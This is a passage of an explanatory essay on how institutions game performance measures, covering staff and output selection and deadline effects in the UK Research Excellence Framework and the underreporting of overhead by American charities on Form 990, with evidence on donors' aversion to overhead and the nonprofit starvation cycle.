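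For the 2021 assessment, the funding bodies let both the old and the new employer submit papers by a researcher who had changed universities. This let universities keep credit for work they had supported, but a university that hired an established researcher could still claim papers written elsewhere.

### Publishing before the deadline

Groen-Xu, Bös and colleagues (2023), in *Short-term incentives of research evaluations*, studied 3,597,272 publications by UK researchers around assessment deadlines. Papers published just before a deadline received fewer citations and appeared in journals with lower impact factors, and both trends reversed abruptly afterwards. Groen-Xu and Coveney give these figures for the run-up to a deadline compared with the period after it:

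| | All UK papers | Papers submitted for assessment |
|---|---|---|
| More journal papers | 4% | 29% |
| Fewer citations over five years | 5% | 16% |

Universities also submitted 60 percent more books from the deadline year. Journals were more likely to retract papers from just before a deadline.

The dispute over these findings began with an earlier version of the study, which used about 400,000 outputs that universities submitted in 2008 and 2014. Groen-Xu, Teixeira and colleagues reported in *Looming REF deadlines lead to a rush in publication* that 35 percent more of these outputs came from the year before the 2008 round's deadline than from the year after. Papers from 2007 had 12 percent fewer citations than papers from 2008, even though they had been out a year longer.

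Steven Hill, then head of research policy at England's funding council, replied in Times Higher Education that selection could explain the citation gap. Universities chose which 2007 papers to submit in 2007, when hardly anyone had cited them, but chose which 2008 papers to submit in 2013, when they could pick those that had become popular. Suppose half of each year's papers eventually get 10 citations and half get 30. A university choosing blindly in 2007 submits papers that average 20, while one choosing in 2013 can submit papers that average 30, even though the two years' work was equally good.

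Groen-Xu and colleagues replied that selection on citations does not explain why the earlier papers were in lower-impact journals, since authors know a journal's impact factor when they submit. This only partly answers the objection, because a university that chooses papers by their citations will also tend to pick papers from high-impact journals. The figures for all UK papers are better evidence, because universities did not select those papers. These figures are also much smaller, so selection probably explains most of the gap among submitted papers, and the deadline itself probably explains a difference closer to 4 or 5 percent.

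Hill also objected that the UK's share of world output fluctuated with the assessments only in low-impact journals, but that is where one would expect rushed papers to go. According to Queen Mary University of London's *REF pushes academics to churn out lower quality research, new study shows*, the same researchers published more steadily in years they spent outside the UK, so a natural cycle of projects probably doesn't explain the fluctuation.

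Publishing a finished paper earlier to meet the deadline is relabelling and does little harm, whereas cutting a project short to meet it is effort shift. The lower citations could reflect rushed work, or authors could be clearing out weak papers that they would have published eventually. In the second case, the deadline would change when the weak papers appear without making science worse overall. To help separate the two explanations, researchers could compare the quality of everything a scientist publishes over a whole cycle with the quality of what similar scientists publish in countries without deadlines.

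The effect on submissions was strongest in slow fields such as history and in departments that relied less on REF money. The second result suggests that reputation and careers matter as well as funding.

### Writing up impact

The RAE judged research outputs. The REF added impact, meaning the effect of research outside universities, which departments describe in case studies.

A small department has a strong reason to polish its case study. In 2029, a department with nine full-time posts will submit 23 outputs and may need only one case study. Each output then accounts for about 2.4 percent of the department's score, while the case study accounts for 25 percent. Two weeks spent on the case study could therefore raise the score far more than two weeks spent on a paper.

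Writing a better account of something that has already happened is relabelling. Departments can also continue a case study from the previous round, and according to Roberts they no longer have to flag it. When a scientist spends less time on basic research and more helping a hospital use the results, that is effort shift, but of a kind the funding bodies want. It is hard to measure how much of a score comes from presentation, because nobody sees a plainly written version of the same case study.

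There is some evidence from the funding bodies' pilot assessment of research culture, another part of the exercise. Coe, who writes about higher education policy, reports that larger institutions scored better purely because they had access to more evidence.

### Whether panels reward the work or the journal

Expert judgement also protects less against gaming if experts rely on the same signals a formula would use. Kelly and Burrows (2011) could predict 83 percent of the variation in sociology results in the 2008 round from journal quality, research income per head and the scale of research activity.

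The correlation does not prove that the panel judged papers by their journals. A department with good sociologists may publish in good journals, win grants and grow, and a panel that reads every page would still give it a high score. Either way, managers who know about the correlation have a reason to push staff towards those journals. Outsiders cannot easily check what the panels did, because the funding bodies publish ratings only as totals for each university and subject. A useful test would give panel members the same papers with and without the journal's name and compare their scores.

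### The rules from 2014 to 2029

The funding bodies have revised the rules on staff and outputs twice since 2014, largely in response to gaming:

| | REF 2014 | REF 2021 | REF 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who count towards a department's size | Those the university chose to enter | All with significant responsibility for research | The same group, taken from national staff records averaged over two years |
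| Outputs | Usually four per person | 2.5 per post on average, between one and five per person | 2.5 per post on average, no minimum, no more than five per person expected |
| University that can submit a mover's paper | The employer on the census date | Both the old and the new employer | One that employed the author at publication or while the research was under way |

In June 2025 REF 2029 announced that it would set no minimum or maximum number of outputs per person, because it aimed to assess institutions instead of individuals. The Royal Historical Society warned that this could concentrate research among a few "star performers", according to Times Higher Education's *REF 2029*. In September the science minister, Patrick Vallance, announced a pause, and in December REF 2029 resumed with a recommended maximum of five per person. Cross explains in *Clear and collaborative REF 2029* that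 universities and researchers had asked for "guardrails".

The funding bodies also changed the weights. Times Higher Education's *Last-minute REF changes ‘show how far things drifted off course’* (2025) reports that research outputs counted for 60 percent in 2021, and that the funding bodies had planned to cut this to 50 percent so that research culture could count for 25 percent. They settled on 55 percent for outputs and 20 percent for the culture section, which they renamed. REF 2029 (2026) confirmed the final rules on November 11, 2026, and universities have until November 2028 to submit.

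The final rules bring back some of the selection that the 2021 rules had stopped. The department with 20 full-time posts, for example, has to submit 50 outputs. In 2021 everyone had to supply at least one, so its 12 weakest researchers would have supplied at least 12. In 2029 ten people can supply all 50. In 2014 a university lost any funding for the post of anyone it left out, but now the ten who submit nothing still count towards the department's size. Wonkhe, a higher education policy site, warned of this when the funding bodies first proposed dropping the limits, and pointed out that universities could also still move staff to teaching-only contracts.

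Universities are expected to stay within the limit of five and must explain why if they exceed it. Under the REF 2029 (2025) rules, as updated in January 2026, panels will not directly score that explanation. They will also see an analysis of how many outputs come from each person, so they could at least see if a department relies on three top researchers.

Late hiring is harder than before but still possible. Dementia Researcher's *REF 2029 final guidance* (2026) explains that a university can submit a paper only if it employed an author who contributed significantly, for at least one day a week and 12 months without a break, in a job that includes research. The employment must cover either the date of publication or part of the period when the author did the research, generally the two years before publication. Hiring someone after the paper is out no longer works. But a university could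 offer a one-day-a-week contract to a professor whose paper is about to appear, and meet the employment test even if the professor had done the research elsewhere. The funding bodies also require the university to have enabled the research, so they could reject such a claim if an audit caught it.

Scholars in the humanities complained that the new link would let a university submit the papers of people it had dismissed. The January version excludes papers that appeared after a compulsory redundancy, but not those published while the author still worked there. The funding bodies also made an exception for books and other long projects, which a new employer can submit if it hires the author within five years of publication. This helps historians who lose their jobs, and also gives universities a reason to hire people with finished books.

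### The case for the assessments

The best evidence that the REF improved research comes from Banal-Estañol and colleagues, who studied economics and business. For each UK university, they built a comparison from several American ones, weighted so that their combined record matched the UK university's from 2001 to 2008. They compared the two from 2009 to 2014, when the stronger rewards of the first REF applied. The UK universities published more than their comparisons, both overall and, by a smaller margin, in top journals.

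Output per author did not change, because the number of authors grew as well. Universities may have hired productive people from abroad or persuaded more of their own staff to publish. Hiring from abroad would help British universities without necessarily increasing the world's research output. The comparison also assumes that nothing else affected the two countries differently after 2008, which is a strong assumption just after a financial crisis.

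Banal-Estañol and colleagues also found a downside to choosing panels strategically. The number of universities submitting to the economics panel fell from 60 in 1992 to 28 in 2014, and many of those that left submitted their economists to the business panel instead. At universities that switched between 2008 and 2014, the share of economics papers in top journals fell relative to the comparison group, and the share of business papers in top journals did not rise to make up for it. Switching panels was nominally a change of label, but it may have changed what these departments valued.

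Defenders can argue that the assessments are meant to encourage much of this behavior. A government that wants better research should be pleased if universities hire stronger researchers, let weaker ones concentrate on teaching and publish fewer minor papers. In a comment under Groen-Xu and Coveney's article, a reader who had worked on Australia's equivalent said that the first round did all this, but that later rounds added little for their cost. The argument is strongest for hiring and for real changes in people's jobs, and it does not cover leaving staff off a list, which changes nobody's research.

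The assessments also let the government account for public money. Groen-Xu and colleagues, who documented the deadline effect, wrote in 2018 that science could suffer more without assessment than it does from the side effects they found. They suggested longer assessment cycles for slower fields.

Australia called off the national research assessment it had planned for 2023, citing the workload for universities, and its education minister asked for a more data-driven approach. New Zealand cancelled its 2026 round while it reviewed its university system. Relying more on data would save experts a great deal of reading, but it would also give scientists more reason to raise their citation counts, as the Italian promotion thresholds did.

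## How charities underreport overhead

American charities classify their own spending and decide how much of it counts as overhead. This gives them more direct control over the numbers people judge them by than British universities have, which can raise their scores by choosing which staff and papers a panel sees.

### The overhead ratio and the program ratio

Most American charities above a certain size file Form 990 each year, a return to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) that anyone can read. Ling and Roberts (2024) explain in *Identical ratios* that the form has more than 20 lines for different kinds of expense, such as salaries, travel and accounting fees. The charity divides each line among programs, management and fundraising. Donors and rating agencies use the totals to calculate two ratios:

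program ratio = program expenses ÷ total expenses

overhead ratio = (management expenses + fundraising expenses) ÷ total expenses

Suppose a charity spends $1,000,000, including $200,000 on management and $100,000 on fundraising, so its overhead ratio is 30 percent. The management figure includes the director's $120,000 salary. If the charity assigns $90,000 of that salary to programs, management falls to $110,000 and the overhead ratio to 21 percent, although everyone does the same work as before. The lower ratio could bring in a lot of money, because the Combined Federal Campaign, which collects donations from US government workers, gave nothing to charities with overhead above 25 percent, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Study Examines Causes Behind Reporting Errors on Federal Tax Returns* (2005).

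Few charities could prove that such a split matches how the director spends the week. In the early 2000s the Urban Institute, a think tank, and Indiana University ran a joint project on how nonprofits account for overhead. *Functional Expense Reporting for Nonprofits* (Wing, Pollak and colleagues, 2006) reports that barely a third of the roughly 1,500 nonprofits the project surveyed tracked staff time by category each pay period. The project also studied nine organizations closely. Eight assigned most employees entirely to one category and had the rest estimate at the end of the year how they had spent their time. The ninth used timesheets, but its fundraiser charged the hours spent writing grant proposals to the programs the grants would pay for.

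The rules count writing such proposals as fundraising. Only 25 percent of the surveyed nonprofits that received foundation grants recorded it that way.

### Joint costs

Some spending serves both programs and fundraising. A cancer charity might mail people a list of symptoms to watch for, with a request for money. The accounting profession's rules let a charity split the cost of such a mailing between the two. Since 1998, the charity has had to record the whole cost as fundraising unless it can show that the mailing's purpose, audience and content all serve the program.

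For example, a $40,000 mailing might have three pages about symptoms and one page asking for money. If it goes to people at high risk of cancer and urges them to get tested, the charity can reasonably report $30,000 as program spending. If it goes to a list of wealthy past donors, all $40,000 counts as fundraising, because the charity chose the readers for their money.

Many mailings fall between these two. One test is whether the charity would have sent the same people the information if it could not have asked them for a donation. If not, adding a page of health tips to the appeal relabels fundraising costs as program costs, even if an accountant could defend the split.

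### Checking charities against their telemarketers

The strongest evidence on underreporting comes from telemarketing, because some states require telemarketers to report how much each campaign raised and how much of it they kept. These reports show that the charity typically received less than a third of what people gave. *Misreporting Fundraising* (Keating, Parsons and Roberts, 2006) compared the telemarketers' reports with the charities' Forms 990.

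A charity can hide a telemarketer's fee by reporting only the money it received after the fee, or by reporting the full amount raised and recording part of the fee as a program expense. Keating and colleagues give the example of a charity that collects $100,000 and spends $60,000 of it on programs, $10,000 on management and $20,000 on fundraising. It then hires a telemarketer who raises another $25,000 and keeps $18,750, and the charity spends the remaining $6,250 on programs.

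| How the charity reports the campaign | Program ratio | Fundraising costs as a share of contributions |
|---|---|---|
| In full, as the rules require | 58% | 31% |
| In full, but with half the fee under programs | 66% | 24% |
| Only the $6,250 it received | 69% | 19% |

The comparison covered eight states from 1995 to 2004 and included 4,063 annual returns from 1,382 nonprofits. In 27 percent of the returns, the nonprofit reported either no fundraising costs or less in contributions than its telemarketers alone had raised, so it had apparently left out their fee. In another 9 percent, it reported at least as much in contributions as the telemarketers had raised, but lower fundraising costs than they had charged.

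Some of these mismatches could arise because a campaign spanned two accounting years, so Keating and colleagues also compared each year's campaigns with three years of the nonprofit's returns added together. Even on this very lenient test, at least 14 percent failed by leaving out the fee and another 4 percent by shifting costs.

The nonprofits that left out the fee were mostly small, with median assets of $255,000, compared with about $3.5 million for those that reported the full amount raised. Among charities with more detailed records, only 52 percent of those that left out the fee used accrual accounting, which records costs when a charity incurs them rather than when it pays them. Of the others, 92 percent used it. Nonprofits with especially expensive campaigns had the strongest reason to leave out the fee, but they were no more likely to do so. Keating and colleagues concluded that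 ignorance of accounting explains more of the misreporting than a wish to look efficient, but they did not estimate what share was deliberate.

The test used by Keating and colleagues is much better at catching small nonprofits than large ones, a weakness they acknowledge. Suppose a telemarketer raises $100,000 for a charity and passes on $30,000 after taking its fee. If a small charity with $50,000 in other donations leaves out the fee, it will report $80,000 in contributions, and the test will catch it because that is less than the telemarketer raised. A large charity that does the same with $5 million in other donations will report $5,030,000 and pass, as long as it lists some fundraising costs. The true rate of misreporting is therefore probably higher than 27 percent, and large charities with competent accountants may account for a larger share of it than of the cases the test catches.

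Leaving out the fee may also have let some nonprofits avoid filing at all. Nonprofits with revenue under $25,000 did not have to file a Form 990, and in 1,024 cases Keating and colleagues could not find a return even though telemarketers had raised at least $25,000.

### Charities that report no fundraising costs

Among nonprofits that received at least $50,000 in contributions in 2000, 37 percent reported spending nothing on fundraising. So did a quarter of those with $1 million to $5 million in contributions, and nearly a fifth of those with more than $5 million. *The Effects of Governance on the Financial Reporting Quality of Nonprofit Organizations* (Yetman and Yetman, 2004) explains that these reports are implausible because the IRS counts even sending receipts to donors and keeping donor lists as fundraising, and sets no minimum below which a charity can ignore the cost.

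A reported zero is sometimes correct, because many large charities consist of several legal entities that each file their own return. If one entity raises money for all of them, the others can truthfully report no fundraising. The nine case studies include five larger groups with this structure, and three of those recorded all or nearly all their overhead in a single entity. Allen, Corradino and McAllister (2024), in *Financially supported nonprofits and IRS Form 990 expense reporting*, therefore caution researchers against treating every zero as an error.

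*Expense misreporting in nonprofit organizations* (Krishnan, Yetman and Yetman, 2006) looked for independent evidence that charities reporting no fundraising expenses did have some. Michelle Yetman told Poets&Quants (*Thought Leadership at UC Davis Graduate School of Management*, 2024) that the study followed a government report that about half of nonprofits reported no fundraising expenses. She said the team searched charities' websites for signs of fundraising and obtained audited accounts for some of the charities. The audited accounts often listed fundraising expenses that were missing from the same charity's Form 990. Such accounts are stronger evidence than a website, which might show only a donation button that costs almost nothing to run.

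Krishnan and colleagues found that misreporting was more common where managers had more to gain from a good ratio, through donations or their own pay. This suggests that some misreporting was deliberate, but the association can't show how much, since charities that depend on donations may simply have more fundraising costs to misclassify.

The case studies show how hard it is to tell whether a charity that reports zero fundraising costs meant to mislead. The project included two such organizations, and both reports were wrong. In one case, the zero looks like a mistake. The organization's audited accounts showed more than $500,000 in fundraising expenses, but a tax specialist at the audit firm had entered zero on the Form 990. When researchers asked about it almost a year later, nobody at the organization had noticed the zero or could explain it.

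On the other hand, *The Quality of Financial Reporting by Nonprofits* (2004), a summary of the case studies, reports that virtually all the errors in classifying expenses made overhead look lower, and says this is "no coincidence". If ten independent mistakes were equally likely to go either way, all ten would lower reported overhead only about once in a thousand times. But some innocent mistakes can go only one way. A manager who doesn't know that writing grant proposals counts as fundraising will always report too little fundraising. Managers may also look harder for mistakes when overhead seems embarrassingly high than when it seems low, which would bias the figures even if nobody lied.

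The project's researchers did not settle how much of the underreporting was deliberate. Patrick Rooney, one of the project's leaders, suggested to CFO (2007) that many charities were manipulating the numbers on purpose. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's account of the findings, charities sometimes hid their costs deliberately but just as often lacked the resources to track them, though neither this view nor Rooney's comes from a count of cases.

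Form 990 can also make overhead look too high. At one organization in the study, volunteers tutored students and paid staff managed the volunteers. Its Form 990 left out the value of the volunteers' time, so its reported overhead was 30 percent, and a local branch of the charity United Way refused the organization funding. Counting that time would have lowered overhead to 12 percent.

### What managers admit

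Kim, Charbonneau and Sowa (2024) estimated in *The Nonprofit Starvation Cycle* that nonprofit managers artificially lower their overhead ratios by about 10 percentage points, with a range of 7 to 16, to compete for funding. They used a numerical version of the list experiment, in which respondents report the sum of several numerical answers instead of a count of true statements.

This is the most direct evidence of deliberate underreporting, because managers can only report adjustments they know they made. An adjustment of that size would turn a true ratio of 30 percent into a reported 20 percent. But an average of 10 points could mean that every manager takes off 10, or that a third take off 30 and the rest report honestly. The method also provides no way to check the answers against anyone's accounts, so some managers may have included allocations that an auditor would accept.

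In a second experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants showed considerable distrust of low reported ratios. If donors shared that distrust, a charity that honestly reported low overhead would have trouble convincing them.

### Ratios that stay the same

When a charity's spending changes a lot, its program ratio should usually change too. For example, a charity that spends $8 million on programs and $2 million on overhead has a program ratio of 80 percent. If it adds $1 million in program spending without new overhead, the ratio rises to about 82 percent. To keep reporting 80 percent, it would have to record $200,000 of program spending as overhead. A manager might do this to avoid raising donors' expectations for the following year.

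Ling and Roberts looked at 4,063 mostly large nonprofits between 2003 and 2015, in years when their total spending changed by more than 5 percent. In 23 percent of those years, the program ratio moved by less than half a percentage point. This was more common among nonprofits whose donations or executive pay had tended to follow the ratio, those with government grants, and those in states that regulate charities more heavily.

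Some of these unchanged ratios must be honest. If total spending grows by 5 percent and overhead by 3 percent, a program ratio of 80 percent rises to only 80.4, which counts as unchanged. A nonprofit may also split each kind of expense between programs and overhead in the same percentages every year because that is easy. Ling and Roberts found the link with incentives only among nonprofits whose ratio stayed the same more than once, so a single unchanged ratio is weak evidence of manipulation. Thirty-seven nonprofits reported the same ratio in every year they were in the sample.

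Two other findings suggest deliberate adjustment. Nonprofits that seemed to adjust a single line mostly used "other expenses", which is hard for outsiders to check. Those that seemed to adjust several mostly used employee benefits, office costs and travel. They rarely touched accounting and legal fees, most of which the form's instructions assign to management. Unchanged ratios also became less common during the recession of 2007 to 2009, when managers had an easy explanation for any change. However, the recession may instead have disrupted budgets so much that fewer ratios stayed the same by chance.

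A lack of accounting staff is a poor explanation for these results, since the average nonprofit in the sample spent about $108 million a year. But the study can't establish what share of the 23 percent was deliberate, because nobody knows how often an honest nonprofit's ratio would stay the same.

### Managers' pay

Chan and Zhang (2021), in *Understanding and Deterring Misreporting in Nonprofits*, ruled out accounting mistakes with an experiment in which the true ratio was known. Texas McCombs' *Why Do Nonprofits Misreport Their Financial Performance?* describes the design. People recruited online chose between a job raising money for a real charity and a job that did not involve a charity. The charity job was randomly assigned to pay less or more than the other. Each person who took the charity job was privately told a program ratio, which set how much of the donations would reach the charity,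 and could report that ratio honestly or inflate it. Other participants played donors, who could rely on the reported ratios or audit them.

Misreporting was about equally common in the low-paid and high-paid groups, but for different reasons. The low-paid job mostly attracted people who cared about the charity, while most people took the high-paid job for the money. Among those who cared about the charity, the low-paid inflated the ratio 33 percent of the time and the high-paid 14 percent. Chan's explanation is that accepting less money gives people a "moral license" to misreport for the cause. Another possibility is that only the most committed people took the low-paid job, and they were more willing to lie for the charity whatever the job paid.

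Fining the charity deterred misreporting more than fining the manager did in the low-paid group, but the reverse was true in the high-paid group.

Evidence on whether performance pay leads to misreporting is mixed. Krishnan and colleagues, as well as Ling and Roberts, found more signs of misreporting where managers' pay followed the ratio. But *Cheating for the Cause* (Hobson, Sommerfeldt and Wang, 2018) found in experiments that performance pay made people less likely to misreport for a charity's benefit. In one experiment, the participants were attending a real charity's conference, and misreporting brought the charity more donations. Boards that tie pay to the ratio probably also pressure managers in other ways, and comparisons of real charities can't separate the effect of that pressure from the effect of pay.

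These experiments show that people will knowingly inflate a ratio for a good cause. The results can't be used to estimate how much of the misreporting on real Forms 990 is deliberate, because an online game leaves out the reputations, colleagues and ambiguous rules involved in running a charity.

### Whether audits and size make a difference

If misreporting came only from a lack of accounting staff, large and audited charities should do almost none of it. In the telemarketing study, nonprofits legally required to have an audit were 34 percentage points less likely to leave out the fee, after adjusting for size and other differences. An audit made no detectable difference to whether a nonprofit moved part of the fee out of fundraising, but that comparison included few unaudited nonprofits.

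Auditors have paid little attention to how charities allocate their expenses, so they may do more about omissions than about allocation. Wing and colleagues, some of whom are accountants, complain that the accounting profession does not treat allocation as an important audit issue. The profession also applies stricter standards to audited accounts than to the Form 990, even though the Form 990 is what donors see.

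Studies also disagree about whether charities that use outside accountants misreport less. Krishnan and colleagues found that they do, while Keating and colleagues found no difference after accounting separately for audits. Outside professionals had prepared the forms containing the two false zeros in the case studies.

Yetman and Yetman looked at other kinds of oversight. At a given size, nonprofits were more likely to report at least some management costs if they had issued bonds, received government grants or received money from a federated fundraiser such as United Way. Bond insurers, for example, can demand to see a charity's books at short notice. This pattern doesn't show whether charities left out the costs deliberately or by mistake, because someone who inspects the books may correct honest mistakes as well as deter dishonest entries.

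Audits are a weak defense against outright fabrication. Yetman and Yetman describe a charity that collected over $100 million a year to pass on to other charities. It wrote checks to them, recorded the payments in its books, then voided the checks and kept the money. It reported no management or fundraising costs, and its auditor approved the accounts every year until two former employees told the authorities.

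Larger charities make ordinary mistakes too. In *Accounting Errors in Nonprofit Organizations*, Burks (2015) searched 5,511 audited financial statements for corrections of earlier errors and found them 60 percent more often than at public companies. About 6 percent of charities report such an error each year, according to Mendoza College of Business' *A Closer Look at the Numbers*. That figure includes errors of every kind, but only those that somebody found and corrected, so we can't use it to work out how much misreported overhead is accidental. But Burks found high error rates among nonprofits of all sizes, which makes it harder to assume that every mistake at a large charity is deliberate.

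Many small charities probably leave out costs because they don't know the rules, while some larger ones probably adjust their allocations knowingly. No study has measured the share of each. The two explanations also overlap. Cohn (2015) reports in *Nonprofits Outpace For-Profits in Accounting Errors* that nonprofits make so many errors partly because they try to keep administrative costs down. An accountant's salary counts as overhead, so a charity that saves money on accounting to improve its overhead ratio may misreport that ratio by accident.

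## Whether pressure on overhead weakens charities

Critics of the overhead ratio think that pressure to keep it low leaves charities increasingly short of computers, training, accountants and other staff, a problem they call the starvation cycle. Donors give less when overhead is high, so charities cut their overhead or hide some of it. Donors then get used to the lower figures and expect other charities to match them, and eventually the cuts damage the charities' work.

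Bridgespan (2009), which advises nonprofits, popularized the idea using findings from the Urban Institute and Indiana University project. The project's researchers found staff without the training their jobs required, computers that didn't work and, at one organization, furniture so old that the movers refused to move it. But a shortage of money could cause these problems even if donors didn't dislike overhead.

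Any step in the argument can be true while the next is false. For example, if charities respond only by changing what they report, donors are misled but the charities aren't weakened by underspending on overhead.

### Whether donors punish overhead

The best-known evidence is a field experiment by Uri Gneezy, Elizabeth Keenan and Ayelet Gneezy, which Uri Gneezy describes in Behavioral Scientist's *The Psychology of Overhead Aversion*. An education foundation wrote to 40,000 Americans who had given to similar causes in the previous five years, asking for money towards a new program that would cost $20,000. The researchers randomly divided them into four groups of 10,000:

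| Group | What the letter said about earlier gifts |
|---|---|
| Control | Nothing |
| Seed | A private donor had given $10,000 |
| Match | A private donor had given $10,000, which would match each new dollar |
| Overhead-free | A private donor had given $10,000, which would cover all the overhead |

The overhead-free letters raised about three times as much as the control letters and nearly twice as much as the next best group, according to Roberto (2015), in *Giving Tuesday*. This was mainly because more people gave.

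Taken literally, the matching offer was better. If overhead were 20 percent, a matched dollar would put $1.60 into the program and an overhead-free dollar would put in $1. Gneezy attributes the preference for the overhead-free offer to people wanting to feel that their own money reaches the cause. But a skeptical donor might assume the foundation would spend the $10,000 anyway. A new dollar would then add 80 cents to the program under the match and a full dollar under the overhead-free offer, so it would make sense to prefer the overhead-free offer.

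The same foundation sent all four letters, so the experiment doesn't show that people avoid charities with high overhead. Online experiments have tested this more directly. In *If Someone Else Pays for Overhead, Do Donors Still Care?*, donations fell as overhead rose when donors had to pay for it. When someone else had already paid, the results were mixed, and an overhead ratio of 33 percent still seemed to deter donors. In *How High Is Too High?*, participants saw a ratio of 5, 20, 35 or 50 percent, and gifts to human service charities dropped substantially at 35 percent.

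Data on real donations point the same way. Hung, Hager and Tian (2023), in *Do donors penalize nonprofits with higher non-program costs?*, combined earlier studies in a meta-analysis and found that donors do penalize these costs. Hung, Lu and Hung (2026), in *Are Donors Sensitive to the Price of Giving?*, did the same for a related measure, the price of giving. This is what a donor has to pay for one dollar of program spending. Leaving taxes aside, it is:

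price of giving = 1 ÷ (1 − overhead ratio)

The price of providing $1 of programs is $1.25 at 20 percent overhead and $1.43 at 30 percent. In the 38 studies that allowed the comparison, a 1 percent higher price was associated with about 0.7 percent lower donations. By that estimate, a charity with 30 percent overhead would raise roughly 9 percent less than a similar one with 20 percent. That is a real loss, but many charities could survive it. Across all 52 studies, the average correlation was only −0.09, so price explains very little of the variation in how much charities raise.

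Some of this link could run the other way, since a charity that receives a large bequest and spends it on programs will report lower overhead as a result. The experiments avoid this problem and also found that people dislike overhead, so this part of the argument holds up well for individual donors. It is weaker for foundations and companies, which Hung, Lu and Hung found to be less sensitive to the price. They suggest that institutions may better understand why a charity needs administrators, or may have to give the money away, since American foundations must pay out 5 percent of their assets a year.

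### Whether charities really spend less

Lecy and Searing (2014), in *Anatomy of the Nonprofit Starvation Cycle*, used tax returns from 1985 to 2007, mostly from larger nonprofits. Average reported overhead fell, and all of the fall was in administration:

| Share of total spending | 1985 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Administration | 19.1% | 15.3% |
| Fundraising | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Total overhead | 20.9% | 18.3% |

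For a charity with a budget of $1 million, the total fall in overhead comes to $26,000 a year. The charity could have cut a part-time bookkeeper, or it could have changed how it fills in the form. Lecy and Searing say they cannot separate real cuts from changes in reporting, and they assume that both happened. Managers' answers in the list experiment implied that they understate their overhead ratios by about 10 points, so a modest increase in underreporting over the period could account for the whole decline.

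The form lists wages, fees and other costs separately, which helps to get around this problem. Counting part of the director's salary as a program cost lowers the overhead ratio but leaves total spending on salaries the same. Lecy and Searing found that staff wages and professional fees shrank as a share of total spending, while executive pay grew. Moving costs between programs and overhead cannot produce that pattern, so more than the ratio must have changed.

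It is less clear that charities were cutting overhead. Staff wages include the pay of people who run programs, and Lecy and Searing could not tell whether charities employed fewer people or paid them less. Professional fees fall if a charity hires its own accountant instead of paying a firm, or if a law firm works for free. Executive pay rises if a charity gives its program managers executive titles.

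The timing gives the theory mixed support. In 1995, the year before GuideStar began making charities' finances easy to look up, reported overhead was 1.6 points below its 1985 level, after adjusting for charities' size and field. It was 3.0 points below in 2003 and 2.5 points below in 2007. More than half of the net decline came before donors could easily compare ratios, so online information can't have caused all of it. The further fall up to 2003 fits the theory, but overhead then rose slightly, even though the rating organization Charity Navigator had started in 2002. Perhaps charities had already cut all they could.

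Lecy and Searing compared nonprofits of the same size in 1998 and 2003, using nearly all those that filed full returns, and found that the median ratio had fallen in most size groups with revenue above $100,000. A change in which charities filed returns therefore probably doesn't explain the decline.

### Whether lower figures change what donors expect

Without this step, charities would respond to donors' preferences only once, and there would be no cycle. Lecy and Searing compare it to a price war. When one charity reports overhead of 15 percent, its rivals feel they have to match it. Each would be better off if they all reported honestly, but a charity that does so alone may lose donors.

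The theory is plausible, but the tax returns can't confirm it because they don't record what donors expected. Overhead would also have fallen if computers made bookkeeping cheaper. The decline was similar in every field, including health. Hospitals get most of their money from patients and insurers, so if donors' expectations were the main cause, one would expect a smaller decline there than among charities that depend on gifts.

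A better test would be whether charities lower their overhead ratios after a nearby rival reports a lower one, and whether the charities that depend most on donations do so fastest. Researchers would also have to ask donors every few years how much overhead they consider acceptable.

The overhead-free appeal helps the charity that uses it but could make things worse for others. charity: water uses a separate group of private donors to pay its overhead, so it can tell everyone else that their whole gift goes to the cause. Gneezy recommends the approach because it raises money. Lecy and Searing call it misleading, because charities that do this spend about as much on overhead as others. Small donors who hear the claim often enough may conclude that a good charity has no overhead, which would hurt any charity without rich backers to pay its overhead.

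### Whether low overhead hurts results

Most charities have no common measure of results, but museums and theaters can count visitors. Altamimi and Liu compared overhead with attendance at 22,328 American arts nonprofits from 2008 to 2018. In *Nonprofits may need to spend about one-third of their budget on overhead*, published in The Conversation, they write that organizations did best when overhead took 35 percent of the budget. Attendance fell by 9 percent at those that spent far too little and by 30 percent at those that spent far too much.

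To find the peak, Altamimi and Liu included both the overhead ratio and its square in their model. Written simply, with r for the ratio:

attendance = a + b × r − c × r²

The model predicts rising attendance until r reaches b ÷ 2c, and falling attendance after that. The curve is symmetrical, so with a peak at 35 percent it predicts the same attendance at 20 percent overhead as at 50. If attendance actually rises until 25 percent and then stays flat for a while, the model can still put a peak somewhere in the flat part. An earlier version with data to 2016 put the peak at 31 percent for all visitors, 30 percent for those who got in free and 37 percent for those who paid. The published article reports an inverted U in several versions of the model, which gives some support for the general shape, but 35 percent is not a precise optimum.

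The pattern also doesn't prove that overhead changes attendance. A museum that draws more visitors can afford a bigger office, and an ambitious new director may both hire administrators and put on better exhibitions. Following the same museums over time controls for lasting differences between them, such as being in a large city, but not for the effect of a new director.

On the other side of the peak, falling attendance can raise the ratio. Suppose a theater spends $650,000 on shows and $350,000 on overhead, which is 35 percent of its spending. If audiences shrink and the theater cancels half the shows, it still has to pay for the office and the accountant. Overhead rises to 52 percent of spending, even though the theater spends the same amount on it as before.

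The study also uses ratios that the organizations reported themselves. A badly run museum may attract few visitors and also leave costs out of its reported overhead, so it would appear to suffer from spending too little on overhead.

Even if the result is causal, it supports only part of the starvation argument, since spending far too much on overhead was associated with a larger drop in attendance than spending far too little. The result also may not apply outside the arts. In the tax data that Lecy and Searing used, human service charities reported overhead about 11 points lower than arts organizations of the same size. Altamimi and Liu reject 35 percent as a new benchmark, pointing out that museums need guards and theaters need to travel.

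There are reasons to expect some harm from very low overhead. IZA World of Labor's *Are overhead costs a good guide for charitable giving?* argues that charities trying to keep overhead low will underinvest in skilled workers. Lecy and Searing cite research that links very low administrative spending to financial vulnerability, presumably because a charity with no administrative spending left to cut has to cut programs when its income falls.

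A funder could find out more by giving similar charities the same amount of extra money and randomly choosing which of them have to spend it on administration. If charities commonly spend too little on administration, the ones with new computers and bookkeepers should be serving more people a few years later than those that put all the money into programs.

### The campaign against the ratio

In 2013 GuideStar, Charity Navigator and the BBB Wise Giving Alliance, a group that checks charities against a set of standards, published a joint letter calling on donors to stop using the overhead ratio to assess how well charities perform. Uchida (2026) describes the letter in *Changing the nonprofit narrative*, written for Candid, GuideStar's successor. Uchida also reports that GiveWell, which looks for charities that do the most good per dollar, rejects the idea that the ratio alone is a good indicator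 of anything.

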